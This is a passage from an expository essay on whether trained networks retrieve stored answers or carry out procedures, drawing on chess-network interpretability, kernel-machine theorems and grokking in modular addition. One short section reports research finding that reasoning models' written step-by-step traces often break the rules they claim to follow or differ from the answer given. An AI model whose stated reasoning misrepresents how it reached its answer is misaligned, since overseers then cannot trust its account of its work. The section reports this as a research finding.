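But new letters would also show no benefit if practice speeds up individual counting steps, as Anderson's theory allows. Counting from K uses the steps K to L and L to M, which someone who practised on A to J has never taken in the experiment. A fairer test uses new problems made from practised steps. For example, someone who has worked out B + 3 by counting has already passed through the answers to B + 1 and B + 2. Jamie Campbell and colleagues (2016) used problems like these in a version of the task where people had to produce the letters along the way, and the gains carried over to the unpractised problems.

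Yalin Chen and Campbell then applied the same test to ordinary addition in three experiments, published in 2018, with 108 participants in total. People who practised problems of the form 0 + N got faster on all such problems, including ones they hadn't practised, as expected if they were using a rule. Practising small sums such as 4 + 3 didn't make people faster on 4 + 2 or 4 + 1, although they got faster on those too as soon as they repeated them. The same adults, in the same sitting, seemed to apply a rule to one kind of sum and remember the answers to another.

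Other researchers have also proposed that people use both rules and memory. Timothy Rickard (1997) argued that on any one trial people either calculate or remember, and that practice changes how often they do each. In the same year, Anderson, Jon Fincham and Scott Douglass proposed that people learning a skill go through four overlapping stages, which include both compiled rules and recall of particular examples.

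Practice sometimes turns reasoning into retrieval, so the defender of the compilation reply is right to take that possibility seriously. But psychologists needed a transfer test to find out when this happens.

### Stored plans that cost more than they save

In the 1980s, AI researchers built programs that used explanation-based learning, a method in which retrieval and procedure are easy to tell apart. Such a program begins with a complete theory of its domain, so it could in principle solve every problem by search. When it solves one, it works out which features of the problem the solution depended on, drops the rest and stores the solution in general form. A planner that has freed a red block from under a blue one might store the rule "to free any block X from under a block Y with nothing on top, put Y on the table". The rule leaves out the colours because the solution didn't depend on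 them.

The program adds nothing it couldn't already have deduced. It only hopes to be faster next time, and Steven Minton showed in 1988 that it can end up slower. Before using a stored rule, the program has to check whether the rule fits the current situation, and it pays for this check even when the rule turns out not to apply. Minton expressed the value of a rule as

$$\text{utility} = (\text{average saving} \times \text{frequency of use}) - \text{average cost of matching}.$$

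A rule that saves 100 milliseconds but applies in one situation out of fifty saves 2 milliseconds on average. If checking whether it applies takes 5 milliseconds each time, the planner is faster without it. A planner that keeps every rule it learns may spend more time looking through them than it would have spent searching from scratch.

In such a system, as in Chollet's picture of stored programs, "retrieving a compiled procedure" is a literal description. Finding a rule and carrying it out are separate steps, and Minton could measure how much work each took. An ordinary network, by contrast, does the same amount of arithmetic for every input of a given length, whatever it has learned, so we can't tell from its running time how much of the work is finding and how much is calculating.

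### A chess engine's search, compiled into weights

Chess provides a literal example of compiling search into a network. Stockfish, a strong chess program, chooses its moves by searching through many possible continuations. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) trained a transformer to predict the results of this search without searching itself. "Amortized" means that the searching was done once, before training, instead of at every move.

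The researchers collected about 530 million different positions from 10 million games that people had played on the website Lichess. Stockfish then spent 50 milliseconds on every legal move in each position and estimated the chance of winning after it. This produced 15.3 billion estimates and would have taken a single machine about 8,864 days. They divided the scale from 0% to 100% into 128 bins and trained the network to predict the right bin for a given position and move. To choose a move, the program uses the trained network to score every legal move and plays the one with the highest score.

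The largest network, with 270 million weights, reached a rating of 2895 against people in fast games on Lichess, which is grandmaster level. It also solved 95.4% of 10,000 chess puzzles, where a solution counted only if every move was right.

Could it have done this with a lookup table? Only 1.33% of the puzzles start from a position in the training data. Even if the network solved all of those, at least 94% of the puzzles were ones that it solved from a starting position it had never met. In ordinary games, 14.7% of test positions also appeared in training, most of them from the first few moves, and after the opening nearly every game leaves the list. A table of 530 million positions has nothing to offer there. The network probably couldn't have stored the table anyway. It had about 57 training estimates for every weight, and at seven bits each they would come to almost 400 bits per weight,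 when a weight normally takes up 32 bits or fewer. (Neighbouring estimates are often similar, so a clever encoding could shrink this a lot, but that would already be more than a plain table.)

Ruoss and colleagues go further and conclude that large transformers can approximate algorithms in general and are more than "mere" statistical pattern recognisers. Their results don't quite support this. A position that never came up in training may still resemble thousands that did, and a network could also do well on it by blending the scores of similar positions or combining many rules of thumb about exposed kings and loose pieces. They did find that depth matters. Among small networks with the same number of weights, one with two layers solved 55% of the puzzles and one with sixteen layers solved 81%. Each layer works on the output of the one before, so this would make sense if the network computes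 in steps. But the four-layer network solved only 41%, so the trend isn't smooth, and many other kinds of processing benefit from depth too.

Against other programs, the network's rating was only 2299, while Stockfish with 50 milliseconds per move got 2713. A chess master who looked at the network's games found occasional tactical mistakes. It also had trouble finishing games it had already won, because training put all of Stockfish's forced wins in the top bin, whether they took three moves or five. With no memory of its previous move, the network could keep switching between winning plans, and sometimes it failed to win. For play on Lichess, the researchers patched this by letting Stockfish pick among the top moves when all of them looked overwhelmingly winning, so the rating of 2895 includes a little real search. The network also couldn't detect when a position was about to occur for the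 third time, which makes the game a draw, because its input left out the earlier moves.

Some of these failures come from the training labels or the input and would affect any method. But the gap to Stockfish means that whatever the network does only partly replaces the search it learned from. The scores alone don't show whether the network does any searching itself.

### Look-ahead inside a chess network

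Finding out requires looking inside the network. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) did this with a different network, the one in the chess program Leela Chess Zero, in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*. Leela normally combines its network with an external search, but they used the network by itself. It is a transformer with 109 million weights and 15 layers, and it treats the 64 squares of the board as a language model treats 64 tokens, so it is possible to examine what the network computes at a particular square.

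Jenner and colleagues started with 900,000 puzzles and kept about 22,500 that Leela's network solved and a weaker version did not, because they assumed rules of thumb would be least useful in those puzzles. In a typical puzzle, the player sacrifices a piece, the opponent captures it, and the player wins with the third move. If the network looks ahead, information about the third move should affect its choice of the first.

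They first ran the network on a slightly changed board, copied its intermediate results for one square, and put them into a run on the original board. In layer 10, replacing the results for the square where the third move would land typically did about as much damage as cutting the probability of the right move from 50% to 13%. Replacing those for any other square did much less damage, except for the square they had altered on the board and the one where the first move lands. So the network was already relying on a square that would matter only two turns later.

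Next they looked for the route this information takes. Attention heads are the components of a transformer that carry information from one position to another, and one of Leela's 360 heads often carried it from the landing square of the third move to that of the first. A single number controls this transfer, out of about 1.5 million such numbers in the network. Setting it to zero could cut the probability of the right move from 50% to 18% or below in more than a tenth of the puzzles. This had a much larger effect than zeroing the other 4,095 numbers in the same head together. Finally, they trained a simple decoder to read the third move from the network's internal numbers. It was right 92% of the time, compared with 15% for the same kind of decoder on a copy of the network with random weights.

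This network's training was quite similar to that of the network that learned from Stockfish, so it gives little reason to say that one learned to look ahead and the other only absorbed the results of looking ahead. This version of Leela learned from records of tree searches by an earlier version. For each position, the training target was the proportion of the search that had gone into each possible move. These proportions show which move the search favoured but contain no information about the replies it considered. The network was learning to reproduce the outcome of a search, and it ended up with internal steps that take future moves into account. What it learned is a very clear case of compiled knowledge because it came from the results of earlier searches, but the network does not choose a move by returning a stored answer.

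Jenner and colleagues acknowledge that they chose puzzles that favour look-ahead and can't describe the algorithm exactly. They also tested only a single line of play, so they don't know whether the network compares alternatives, as a search would. In a follow-up, *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) found evidence that the same network considers several sequences of moves. It can process information about the board up to seven moves ahead, though this varies a great deal between positions.

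In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) read off the move that Leela's network would play if it stopped after each layer. In many puzzles, the right move ranked first at an intermediate layer but not at the last one. Using the filters from Jenner and colleagues, Sandmann and colleagues found 8,648 of these "forgotten" puzzles, compared with 23,601 that the network solved. Nearly half of the forgotten puzzles ended in checkmate.

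To check whether the look-ahead had failed, the researchers repeated the earlier tests on the forgotten puzzles and found much the same pattern, with somewhat smaller effects. The decoder could still read the third move up to 79% of the time. But the network's preference in its late layers had shifted towards safe moves. In 87% of the forgotten puzzles the solution involved a sacrifice, and in 68% the network chose a quiet move instead. When the researchers shifted the network's internal numbers away from caution, it solved 71.7% of the puzzles it had been getting wrong.

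The training target didn't cause the errors either. When Sandmann and colleagues ran these puzzles through the search that had produced the training data, it put an average of 93.1% of its effort into the right move. The positions had most likely never come up in training. Their explanation is that caution usually works in the games the network learned from, and the network also plays cautiously in positions where caution loses. They tested the causes in only one network and don't know exactly how it represents caution, but the steering result is hard to explain if caution played no part.

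This gives some support to defenders of retrieval. A network can contain a procedure and still give the answer that its training makes most typical, so finding the procedure doesn't guarantee that it controls the output. But it also weakens their argument, often made when a model fails on an unusual problem, that the model never had a method for solving it. In these puzzles, the model failed even though it had a method that had found the answer.

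### Training on a checker's verdicts

Kambhampati's group uses the language of compilation most directly when writing about reasoning models. In *(How) Do Reasoning Models Reason?*, Kambhampati, Stechly and Valmeekam (2025) describe the training as a loop. The model makes several attempts at each problem, training shifts the weights towards the attempts that a verifier passed, and the adjusted model tries again. They say this amounts to "iteratively compiling reasoning into retrieval".

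The loop can only work if the model already succeeds sometimes. If each attempt has probability $p$ of being right, the chance of at least one success in $k$ independent attempts is $1 - (1-p)^k$. With 64 attempts and a success rate of one in ten, the verifier almost always has a right answer to select. With a success rate of one in a thousand, 94% of batches contain no right answer, and the model learns nothing from them.

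Kambhampati and colleagues use this to explain why the training has to go in stages. On a task such as multiplication, where problems can get longer without limit, a model trained on problems of one length becomes rapidly less accurate as the problems get longer. Each stage raises its success rate on somewhat longer problems, until it produces enough right answers for the next stage to use. They describe the final model as a better generator of guesses that still needs an external checker wherever correctness matters.

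That description seems fair, but it fits poorly with the word "retrieval". For training to move from five-digit to six-digit multiplication, the model has to get some six-digit problems right before it has been rewarded for any. A cache of five-digit answers would never produce a correct six-digit answer, so the verifier would have nothing to select. If the loop does extend the range, then, the model must carry something over from one length to the next. It might be a procedure, a loose blend of similar cases that is right just often enough, or something left over from pretraining. The loop's success doesn't show which, but it does rule out a store of finished answers. Kambhampati and colleagues also cite a saying attributed to the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, that intelligence means shifting the test part of generate-and-test into the generate part. If Minsky was right, a generator that has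 absorbed its tester has become more intelligent, and it would be odd to describe that change as merely starting to retrieve.

They conclude that "the jury is still out" on whether reasoning models have become independent enough of the content of their pretraining to go beyond approximate retrieval. They suspect that some of the gains come from heavy training on material close to the benchmarks, and small changes to a prompt can undo them. But the models have also begun to solve planning problems with renamed actions, which earlier models almost never did. Saying the jury is still out implies that evidence could settle the question, so in this passage at least they are using "retrieval" in the process sense.

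They argue more firmly that the intermediate text is poor evidence of reasoning. They tested models that other researchers had trained to write out the steps of A*, a standard search algorithm that keeps a list of places still to explore and repeatedly picks the most promising. The models' output looked like a run of A*, but a significant fraction broke the algorithm's rules. Some runs tried to remove places that weren't on the list, and others found one plan and then gave a different one as the answer. The test problems were the same kind as the training problems, so unfamiliar inputs can't explain the errors. Some of the invalid runs still ended in the right answer.

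Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) describes another result from the group, in which a model did no worse at a formal reasoning task when all the correct traces were replaced with wrong or irrelevant ones. It should have done worse if its answers depended on following valid written steps. This is good evidence against reading the text as a record of how the model got its answer, but it doesn't show what happens in the weights while the model produces that text. Leela's network writes no steps, and researchers found evidence that it looks ahead by changing its internal numbers and seeing its move change.

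## Does every trained network compare new inputs with its training examples?

The chess studies each examined only one or two networks, but a defender of the compilation reply can also appeal to a theorem that covers nearly all trained networks. *Every Model Learned by Gradient Descent Is Approximately a Kernel Machine* (Pedro Domingos, 2020) shows how to write a network's output as a sum over its training examples, each weighted by its similarity to the new input.

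A kernel machine is an older kind of learning program that works this way quite literally. It stores training examples, and to answer a query $x$ it computes

$$y(x) = \sum_i a_i K(x, x_i) + b.$$

The kernel $K$ measures how similar the query is to the stored example $x_i$, the coefficient $a_i$ sets how strongly and in which direction that example affects the answer, and $b$ is a constant. Domingos describes this as a method that "simply memorizes the data and uses it directly for prediction", and he says deep networks are approximately equivalent to it. If networks also do this while they answer, then premise 4 of the compilation reply is true even on the process reading, and the look-ahead in Leela's network would be a comparison with stored positions.

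### From one training step to a sum over examples

Gradient descent, the standard way to train a network, repeatedly moves each weight a little in the direction that reduces the error on the training examples, and moves it further where the error falls more steeply. The total error, or loss $L$, has one term for each example. If the steps are very small, training becomes a smooth motion in which the weight $w_j$ changes at the rate

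$$\frac{dw_j}{dt} = -\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_j}.$$

Now take any query $x$, whether or not it was in the training data. As the weights move, the network's answer $y(x)$ moves too, and its rate of change adds up the effects of all the weights:

$$\frac{dy(x)}{dt} = \sum_j \frac{\partial y(x)}{\partial w_j}\,\frac{dw_j}{dt}.$$

The weights move only because of the training examples. Let $L'_i$ be the rate at which the loss grows as the network's answer on example $i$ increases, so that $L'_i$ is negative when this answer is too low. By the chain rule, $\partial L/\partial w_j = \sum_i L'_i\, \partial y(x_i)/\partial w_j$. Substituting this into the previous equation and collecting the terms for each example gives

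$$\frac{dy(x)}{dt} = -\sum_i L'_i\, K_t(x, x_i), \qquad K_t(x, x_i) = \sum_j \frac{\partial y(x)}{\partial w_j}\,\frac{\partial y(x_i)}{\partial w_j}.$$

$K_t$ is the tangent kernel at time $t$. An input's gradient lists how sensitive the network's answer on that input is to each weight. The tangent kernel takes the dot product of two inputs' gradients, multiplying them entry by entry and adding up the products. The result is large when the same weights affect both answers in the same direction, so correcting the answer on $x_i$ also shifts the answer on $x$ the same way. If the two answers depend on entirely different weights, the result is zero and correcting one does not change the other.

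Adding up all the changes from the start of training to its end at time $T$ gives

$$y(x) = y_0(x) - \sum_i \int_0^T L'_i\, K_t(x, x_i)\, dt,$$

where $y_0(x)$ is the untrained network's answer. This is already a sum over examples. To give it the form of a kernel machine, Domingos defines the path kernel $K(x, x_i) = \int_0^T K_t(x, x_i)\,dt$, which totals the similarity along the path the weights took. He then multiplies and divides each term by it:

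$$y(x) = \sum_i a_i K(x, x_i) + b, \qquad a_i = -\frac{\int_0^T L'_i K_t(x, x_i)\,dt}{\int_0^T K_t(x, x_i)\,dt}, \qquad b = y_0(x).$$

The coefficient $a_i$ is an average of how strongly example $i$ influenced the network during training, weighted towards the times when the network treated $x$ and $x_i$ as alike.

The derivation requires that the network's output vary smoothly with its weights and that the loss vary smoothly with the output. It also assumes infinitely small training steps, each of which uses the whole training set. It applies regardless of how many layers the network has, what task it learned or how well it learned it.

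### Doubling as a comparison with two examples

The simplest useful example is a network with one weight, $f(x) = wx$, which starts at $w = 0$ and learns from two examples, (1, 2) and (2, 4). The loss is half the squared error. The derivative of the output with respect to $w$ is $x$, so the tangent kernel is $x \cdot x'$ and stays the same throughout training. The weight grows at the rate $(2 - w) \cdot 1 + (4 - 2w) \cdot 2 = 10 - 5w$, so at time $t$ it equals $2(1 - e^{-5t})$, which approaches 2.

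During training, the answer on the first example falls short by $2e^{-5t}$, which adds up over time to 0.4. The answer on the second falls short by $4e^{-5t}$, which adds up to 0.8. Because the kernel is constant, we can use $x \cdot x'$ as the similarity score and these totals as the coefficients:

$$f(x) = 0.4\,(x \cdot 1) + 0.8\,(x \cdot 2) = 2x.$$

For $x = 1000$, the formula gives $400 + 1600 = 2000$. Comparing the query with the training inputs 1 and 2 is the same function as doubling it, so the answer is right even far outside the training data. *Can neural networks extrapolate?* (Courtois, Morel and Arias, 2022) shows that for linear models like this one, the formula is exact even when the training steps are not tiny.

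The kernel formula can give answers outside the range of its examples' answers, unlike an average of neighbours' answers. Each coefficient is a fifth of the right answer for its example, so at $x = 1000$ the formula multiplies the answer 2 by 200 and the answer 4 by 400. In an average, those weights would have to add up to 1.

When the trained network receives 1000, it multiplies that input by 2, the only number it stores. If it had learned from the single example (3, 6), it would also have ended at $w = 2$, and the theorem would describe its answer as a comparison with 3, with a coefficient of 2/3. If someone had typed in $w = 2$, there would be no examples to compare the input with. The network does the same multiplication in all these cases, so the sum over examples describes how the weight came to be 2.

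Domingos says that a network's weights are a superposition of its training examples rather than a list, so the network compares a query with all of them at once, and neither the storage nor the time grows with their number. This is true of the doubling network, whose weight of 2 is 0.4 × 1 + 0.8 × 2. But 2 is also 2/3 × 3, so nobody could tell from the weight which examples went into it. Someone may well be able to recover some examples from a large network's weights, as when a language model recites a passage. That depends on the network, but the theorem holds whether or not anyone can recover them.

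### Coefficients that change with the query

In an ordinary kernel machine, the coefficients stay the same for every query once training ends. In the theorem, each $a_i$ depends on the query $x$ because it is an average weighted by $K_t(x, x_i)$. The term $b$ also depends on $x$, since it is the untrained network's output for that query. Domingos points this out in a remark after the proof, adding that the coefficients still play a similar role to ordinary ones, because examples that affected the loss more during training get more weight.

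Because the coefficients depend on the query, the formula's resemblance to a kernel machine contributes very little. If the coefficients could vary freely, any function would fit the formula. One could take a single example and, for each query, choose whatever coefficient produces the desired answer. The theorem does have content, because the derivation determines the coefficients, but that content is mainly in the integral from which the formula came. Courtois and colleagues also find the varying coefficients hard to interpret and prefer the integral. They point out that the exact match with a kernel machine is in the network's rate of change at each moment of training.

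Domingos offers another version in which every coefficient is −1 and the loss terms move inside the kernel. This doesn't solve the problem, because a kernel has to be symmetric. The new function depends on the errors on $x_i$ but not on those on $x$, so swapping the two inputs generally changes its value.

Bell, Geyer and colleagues (2023), in *An Exact Kernel Equivalence for Finite Classification Models*, repaired the theorem for finite classification networks. They require a kernel machine's coefficients to be independent of the query, and they follow the actual steps of training instead of a smooth path. Within each step, the training examples' gradients stay fixed at their starting values, while the query's gradient changes as the weights move. Averaging the query's gradient along each step gives an exact formula for an ordinary finite network, but the formula contains a separate kernel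 machine for every training step.

For classifiers trained with cross-entropy, these machines combine into one. Cross-entropy, the loss that language models use in pretraining, is $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the network assigns to the right answer. If we treat $\log p$ as the network's output, the slope of the loss is always −1, so the coefficients never change. The untrained network must also give the same output for every input, so Bell and colleagues set the weights of its last layer to zero. Their kernel must treat a training example differently from an identical query. Under these conditions, they reproduced the output of realistic networks, including small image classifiers, to the precision of the computer.

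So for these networks, the varying coefficients are no longer an objection. But using the exact formula requires all the training examples and a copy of the weights from every step of training, while the network needs neither to produce an output. Two calculations can always give the same result and still be different, as looking up a sum in a table is different from adding the numbers in columns.

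Developers usually train on random batches of examples and use methods such as Adam, which carries over part of its previous movement and adjusts the step size for each weight. *On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization* (Guo, He and Morel, 2026) extends Domingos's formula to Adam and three other common methods. The extended formula approximates the network's average output over the random choice of batches, with an error that shrinks in proportion to the step size. The result requires smoothness, so it doesn't fully cover networks built with ReLU, a popular function that replaces negative numbers with zero and therefore has a kink there.

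Guo and colleagues describe prediction as "kernel-weighted retrieval" of information from the training examples, and they say this information is in the weights. Their description is close to a mathematical form of the compilation reply. However, their formula uses gradients from every moment of training, and a finished network has only its final weights.

### Fixed similarity and learned similarity

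For some models, comparing the input with training examples is a practical way to compute the answer. *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory* (Roberts and Yaida, 2021) discusses models that take a fixed list of features of the input, multiply each by a weight and add up the results. After fitting such a model, a programmer can store the weights and discard the examples, or keep the examples and compare each query with every one of them by taking the dot product of their features, without ever working out the weights. Both methods give identical predictions. Storing weights takes less computation when there are few features, but comparing examples can take less when there are a huge number. Roberts and Yaida call these dual descriptions of one model, but a computer running the model carries out one or the other.

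Some idealised neural networks belong to this family. As a network's layers become wider, each weight needs to move less during training, and in the limit of infinite width the tangent kernel stays exactly as it was at random initialisation. One can then calculate how much each training example will count towards each query before the network is trained on any correct answers. Such a network can only combine the random features it started with.

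This can be a severe restriction. In *Kernel Methods and Multi-layer Perceptrons Learn Linear Models in High Dimensions*, Sahraee-Ardakan, Emami and colleagues (2022) proved that a large class of fixed kernels, including those of infinitely wide networks, does no better than a linear model when the inputs have many features and are spread over all directions, and the number of examples grows only in proportion to the number of features. They present this mainly as a warning about that setting, which theorists often use, and cite work in which networks with a fixed number of hidden units far outperform linear models.

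Networks of ordinary width can change their kernel during training, and a tiny example shows how. Take a network with two inputs that computes $f = u\,(v_1 x_1 + v_2 x_2)$ and starts with $u = 3$ and $v_1 = v_2 = 0$. Its tangent kernel is

$$9\,x_1 x'_1 + 9\,x_2 x'_2,$$

so both inputs count equally. Now train it with the same loss as before on two examples, one where the input (1, 0) should give 20 and one where (0, 1) should give 0. It ends with $u = 5$, $v_1 = 4$ and $v_2 = 0$, and so computes $20x_1$. The tangent kernel has become

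$$41\,x_1 x'_1 + 25\,x_2 x'_2.$$

The first input now counts for more in deciding which cases are alike, because only it affected the right answer. If the two right answers had been swapped, the second input would count for more instead. If training had adjusted only $v_1$ and $v_2$, the network would have learned the same function, $20x_1$, but its kernel would not have changed. The kernel therefore depends on both the function the network learned and how it learned it.

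Roberts and Yaida call this kind of change representation learning and conclude that "finite-width networks are not kernel methods". Domingos argues nearly the opposite, that the features are the gradients of a function the designers fixed in advance and gradient descent merely selects among them. In his view, this casts doubt on the idea that deep networks discover new representations.

Roberts and Yaida reserve the term "kernel method" for a similarity measure that stays fixed during training, while Domingos also allows one that is learned, so their mathematics doesn't conflict. The difference still matters for the retrieval view. If the kernel is fixed, the claim that the network compares the query with its examples has consequences that one can work out in advance and check. A learned kernel leaves the network's standard of similarity to be explained, and that standard could embody a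 rule. Guo and colleagues note that the best networks consistently beat their fixed-kernel counterparts by wide margins, so the fixed case is a poor guide to the networks people argue about.

### Similar in what respect?

The philosopher Nelson Goodman raised a general objection to explanations of this kind in his 1972 essay *Seven Strictures on Similarity*. Any two things are alike in some respects and different in others, so calling them similar conveys very little unless we specify which respects matter. At an airport, an onlooker might group suitcases by colour and size, the pilot by weight, and the passengers by owner.

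Domingos counts two inputs as similar if their gradients pointed the same way during training. This answers Goodman's objection by specifying the respect in which they are similar, but the standard comes from the network whose behaviour it was supposed to explain. To find out which inputs a network treats as alike, one has to work out how its weights affect its answers, and those inputs might not resemble each other in any ordinary sense. Domingos observes that the peaks of a sine wave are all close together by this standard, however far apart they lie. A network that groups them together has, in effect, learned the wave's period.

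In the doubling example, the kernel gives 1 and 1000 a score of 1000, but gives 1 and itself a score of only 1. Hahn and Chater required similarity to be greatest between identical items, so by their definition this score doesn't measure similarity. Dividing out the size of the numbers turns the kernel into cosine similarity, which is exactly 1 for every pair of positive numbers. The query 1000 is then as similar to 1 as it is to 2 or to itself, so the comparison doesn't single out any example as a better guide than another.

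### Does the theorem rule out extrapolation?

Domingos thinks his result helps explain why deep networks are brittle. Their performance can drop quickly as a query moves away from the nearest training example, and he says we should expect this of kernel methods when inputs have many dimensions. But that expectation comes from kernels whose scores shrink with distance. The path kernel's scores needn't shrink, and in the doubling example they grow. Bell and colleagues used their exact kernel to examine a classifier and found high confidence in regions far from any training point. That confidence may well be misplaced, but it shows that the training examples still had influence there.

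Courtois and colleagues tested extrapolation by training a standard image network to fill in closed outlines, using about 10,000 shapes. A simple program can do this by scanning each row of the image from left to right and counting how often it meets the outline. A pixel is inside when the count is odd. On new shapes of the same kind, the network's filled-in areas overlapped with the correct ones by 99.8%. On an outline much more intricate than those in training, the overlap dropped to 51%, so the network had not learned the counting rule.

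They then built a network to suit the rule and trained it on single rows of 128 pixels. Small versions could represent the rule but didn't learn it unless training began very close to the solution. Larger versions did learn it. After training on rows with 10 marks, the network had an error of only $10^{-7}$ on rows with 20. But a slight change to the design, such as widening one filter, stopped it from learning the rule.

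Another of their experiments closely matches the conditions of Domingos's theorem. Each input had 64 positions with marks at two of them, and the task was to determine whether the middle position lay between the marks. Nearest neighbours are unreliable here because two inputs equally far from a query can have different answers. The researchers trained a smooth network, using the whole training set at every step. After training on 1,024 examples, it classified all 2,016 possible inputs correctly. With more than two marks, networks trained the same way lost accuracy outside the training set, but switching to the Adam optimizer fixed this.

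Courtois and colleagues read their results as support for Domingos, concluding that a network learns only by similarity and that nothing guarantees it will extrapolate. They are right that there is no guarantee, but his theorem can't explain the failures, because it applies equally to the network that answered every possible input correctly. It also can't show whether that network was blending examples.

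The formula holds at every moment of training. If the technical conditions are met, it applies to a network that has only memorised its training sums in modular addition (where numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock), and to the same network later, once it has learned a general method. The output can be written as a weighted sum over the training examples in both cases, so citing that sum gives no reason to think that the network is retrieving in either case. To tell the two cases apart, one has to examine something that changed between them, such as the steps the network takes to reach an answer or how well it does on sums it never saw.

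## How do trained networks add numbers?

Researchers have followed that change most closely in addition modulo 113, where the numbers run from 0 to 112 and then start again at 0, so that 100 + 50 is 37. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a small transformer on these sums and worked out from its weights how it computed the answers.

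### From memorised sums to a method

There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible sums, and the training set contained 30% of them, about 3,800. The network received each number as a separate symbol, with nothing to indicate its digits or size. Within about 1,400 passes through the training set, it had memorised the training sums but still failed on the others. Its accuracy on the others showed no visible improvement for thousands more passes, then climbed to nearly 100% after around 10,000 passes in total. Researchers call this late generalisation "grokking".

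This network has more than 200,000 weights, easily enough to store a full table of 12,769 entries, so the size argument that rules out a table of twenty-digit sums doesn't apply. Finding out how the network adds therefore requires examining its internal computations.

The trained network turns addition into rotation. Its first layer, the embedding, is a table with a row of 128 learned values for each of the 113 symbols. Each row encodes its number's position on a circle as a cosine and a sine. For the number $a$ these are $\cos(wa)$ and $\sin(wa)$, where $w = 2\pi k/113$ for some whole number $k$. Adding one therefore moves the position by $k/113$ of a turn. With $k = 14$, the number 100 is 44/113 of the way round, since 14 × 100 leaves a remainder of 44 when divided by 113, and the number 50 is 22/113 of the way round. Their angles add up to 66/113 of a turn, which is the position of 37.

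The network has only the sines and cosines, so it can't simply add the angles. It combines them using two identities from school trigonometry:

$$\cos(w(a+b)) = \cos(wa)\cos(wb) - \sin(wa)\sin(wb),$$
$$\sin(w(a+b)) = \sin(wa)\cos(wb) + \cos(wa)\sin(wb).$$

The attention heads and the layer of neurons after them do these multiplications approximately. (A neuron here is a single number inside the network that is large for some inputs and small for others.) The last layer then gives every candidate answer $c$ a score,

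$$\cos(w(a+b-c)) = \cos(w(a+b))\cos(wc) + \sin(w(a+b))\sin(wc),$$

which reaches its maximum of 1 when $c$ is the right answer.

One circle isn't enough to make the right answer stand out. With $k = 14$, the number 29 sits right next to 37, so it scores 0.998 as an answer to 100 + 50. With $k = 35$, 29 and 37 are on nearly opposite sides, and 29 scores −0.99. The network adds the scores from five circles, with $k$ equal to 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five counted equally, 37 would score 5 and 29 about 1.4.

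A formula can match a network's outputs without describing how the network produces them, as the kernel formulas showed. Nanda and colleagues therefore removed parts of the calculation. Deleting any of the five frequencies from the output scores greatly increased the network's error, while keeping only those five reduced it by 70%. They also identified ten directions in the neurons' activity, a cosine and a sine for each circle. Keeping only these directions halved the error, and removing them made the network perform worse than random guessing. So the network's answers depend on these intermediate results, and the rest of its activity makes the answers slightly worse.

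Applying the same deletions to copies of the network saved earlier in training shows that the method began developing before the network could solve unseen sums. Between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes, accuracy on unseen sums hardly changed, but removing the five frequencies increasingly harmed performance on the memorised sums. The network was already coming to rely on the method for those sums. Over roughly the next 5,000 passes, it gradually lost the memorised answers and began to solve unseen sums correctly.

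Nanda and colleagues attribute the fading to weight decay, a common part of training that keeps shrinking every weight towards zero, so that only weights which help reduce the error stay large. Without it or some similar pressure, their networks didn't grok. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on network internals, describes a related explanation by Varma and colleagues, who see grokking as a competition between a memorising circuit and a generalising one. Memorising needs more weight with every extra sum, while the general method needs about the same for any number of sums. From this explanation, they predicted that a network that had grokked would go back to memorising if training continued on few enough examples. They then observed this and named it "ungrokking".

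The training sums never changed, which matters for the compilation reply. If we judge retrieval by origin, the network was retrieving just as much after 14,000 passes as after 1,400. But after 1,400 passes it could answer only the sums it had stored, while after 14,000 it answered about 8,900 sums it had never been given. For thousands of passes in between, it relied partly on stored answers and partly on a method that worked for new sums.

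### The same sums and a different method

Training on modular sums doesn't always lead to this method. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained similar networks on addition modulo 59. A standard transformer learned the method above, which they call the Clock. They also trained a version with fixed attention, so that it couldn't easily multiply its two inputs. That network placed the numbers on circles too, but added them in a different way.

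On a clock face, for example, 10 + 3 and 11 + 2 both come to 1 o'clock, and the midpoints of the two pairs lie on the same line through the centre. All pairs with the same sum have their midpoints on the same line, so the network can average the positions of two numbers and determine which line the result is closest to. The regions around these lines look like slices of pizza, which gave the method its name.

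The Pizza method has a weakness that the Clock lacks. The numbers 1 and 7 are opposite each other, so their midpoint is the centre of the clock, which lies on every line. The numbers 2 and 8 have the same midpoint, so it doesn't distinguish their sum, 10, from the first pair's sum, 8. A network that uses this method should have weaker scores for nearly opposite pairs, and Zhong and colleagues found this pattern. On each of the three main circles, the Pizza formula accounted for about 99% of the variation in the network's scores, compared with about 75% for the Clock formula. When they left the network only one circle, it got 32.8% of sums right. With three circles it got 91.4%, since pairs that are opposite on one circle usually aren't on another.

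Other networks in the study ran several imperfect copies of the Pizza method in parallel, and some didn't use circles. Small changes to a network's design or its random starting weights could change which method it learned, even with identical training data. This supports kripken's argument that the data don't determine which algorithm a network will use.

These networks clearly meet one criterion for telling a procedure from a table, because they have intermediate results that matter. *Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry* (2026) reports the same for networks trained on modular sums in several artificial languages, where five periodic components were both necessary and sufficient to preserve the solution. Leaving examples out of training also does little harm, provided that each number appears somewhere in the training set. In the network of Nanda and colleagues, each number occurred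 in about 68 of the training sums.

The network runs a procedure, but a much more limited one than the column addition children learn at school. It can only add modulo 113, because its circles are divided into 113 steps. It also relies on a lookup table, the embedding, which has a row for each number. If a number had been missing from every training sum, its row would contain no useful position on the circles, so the network could not use trigonometry to add it. Doubling the modulus doubles the rows in the embedding but quadruples the number of sums, so storage grows more slowly than in a table of sums. Column addition needs no new entries as numbers get longer. The network also learned only one task, so nobody could see whether it would reuse the method in another.

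### Many narrow rules

Large language models learn what arithmetic they can from general text, rather than from training designed around sums. Researchers disagree about what the models learn.

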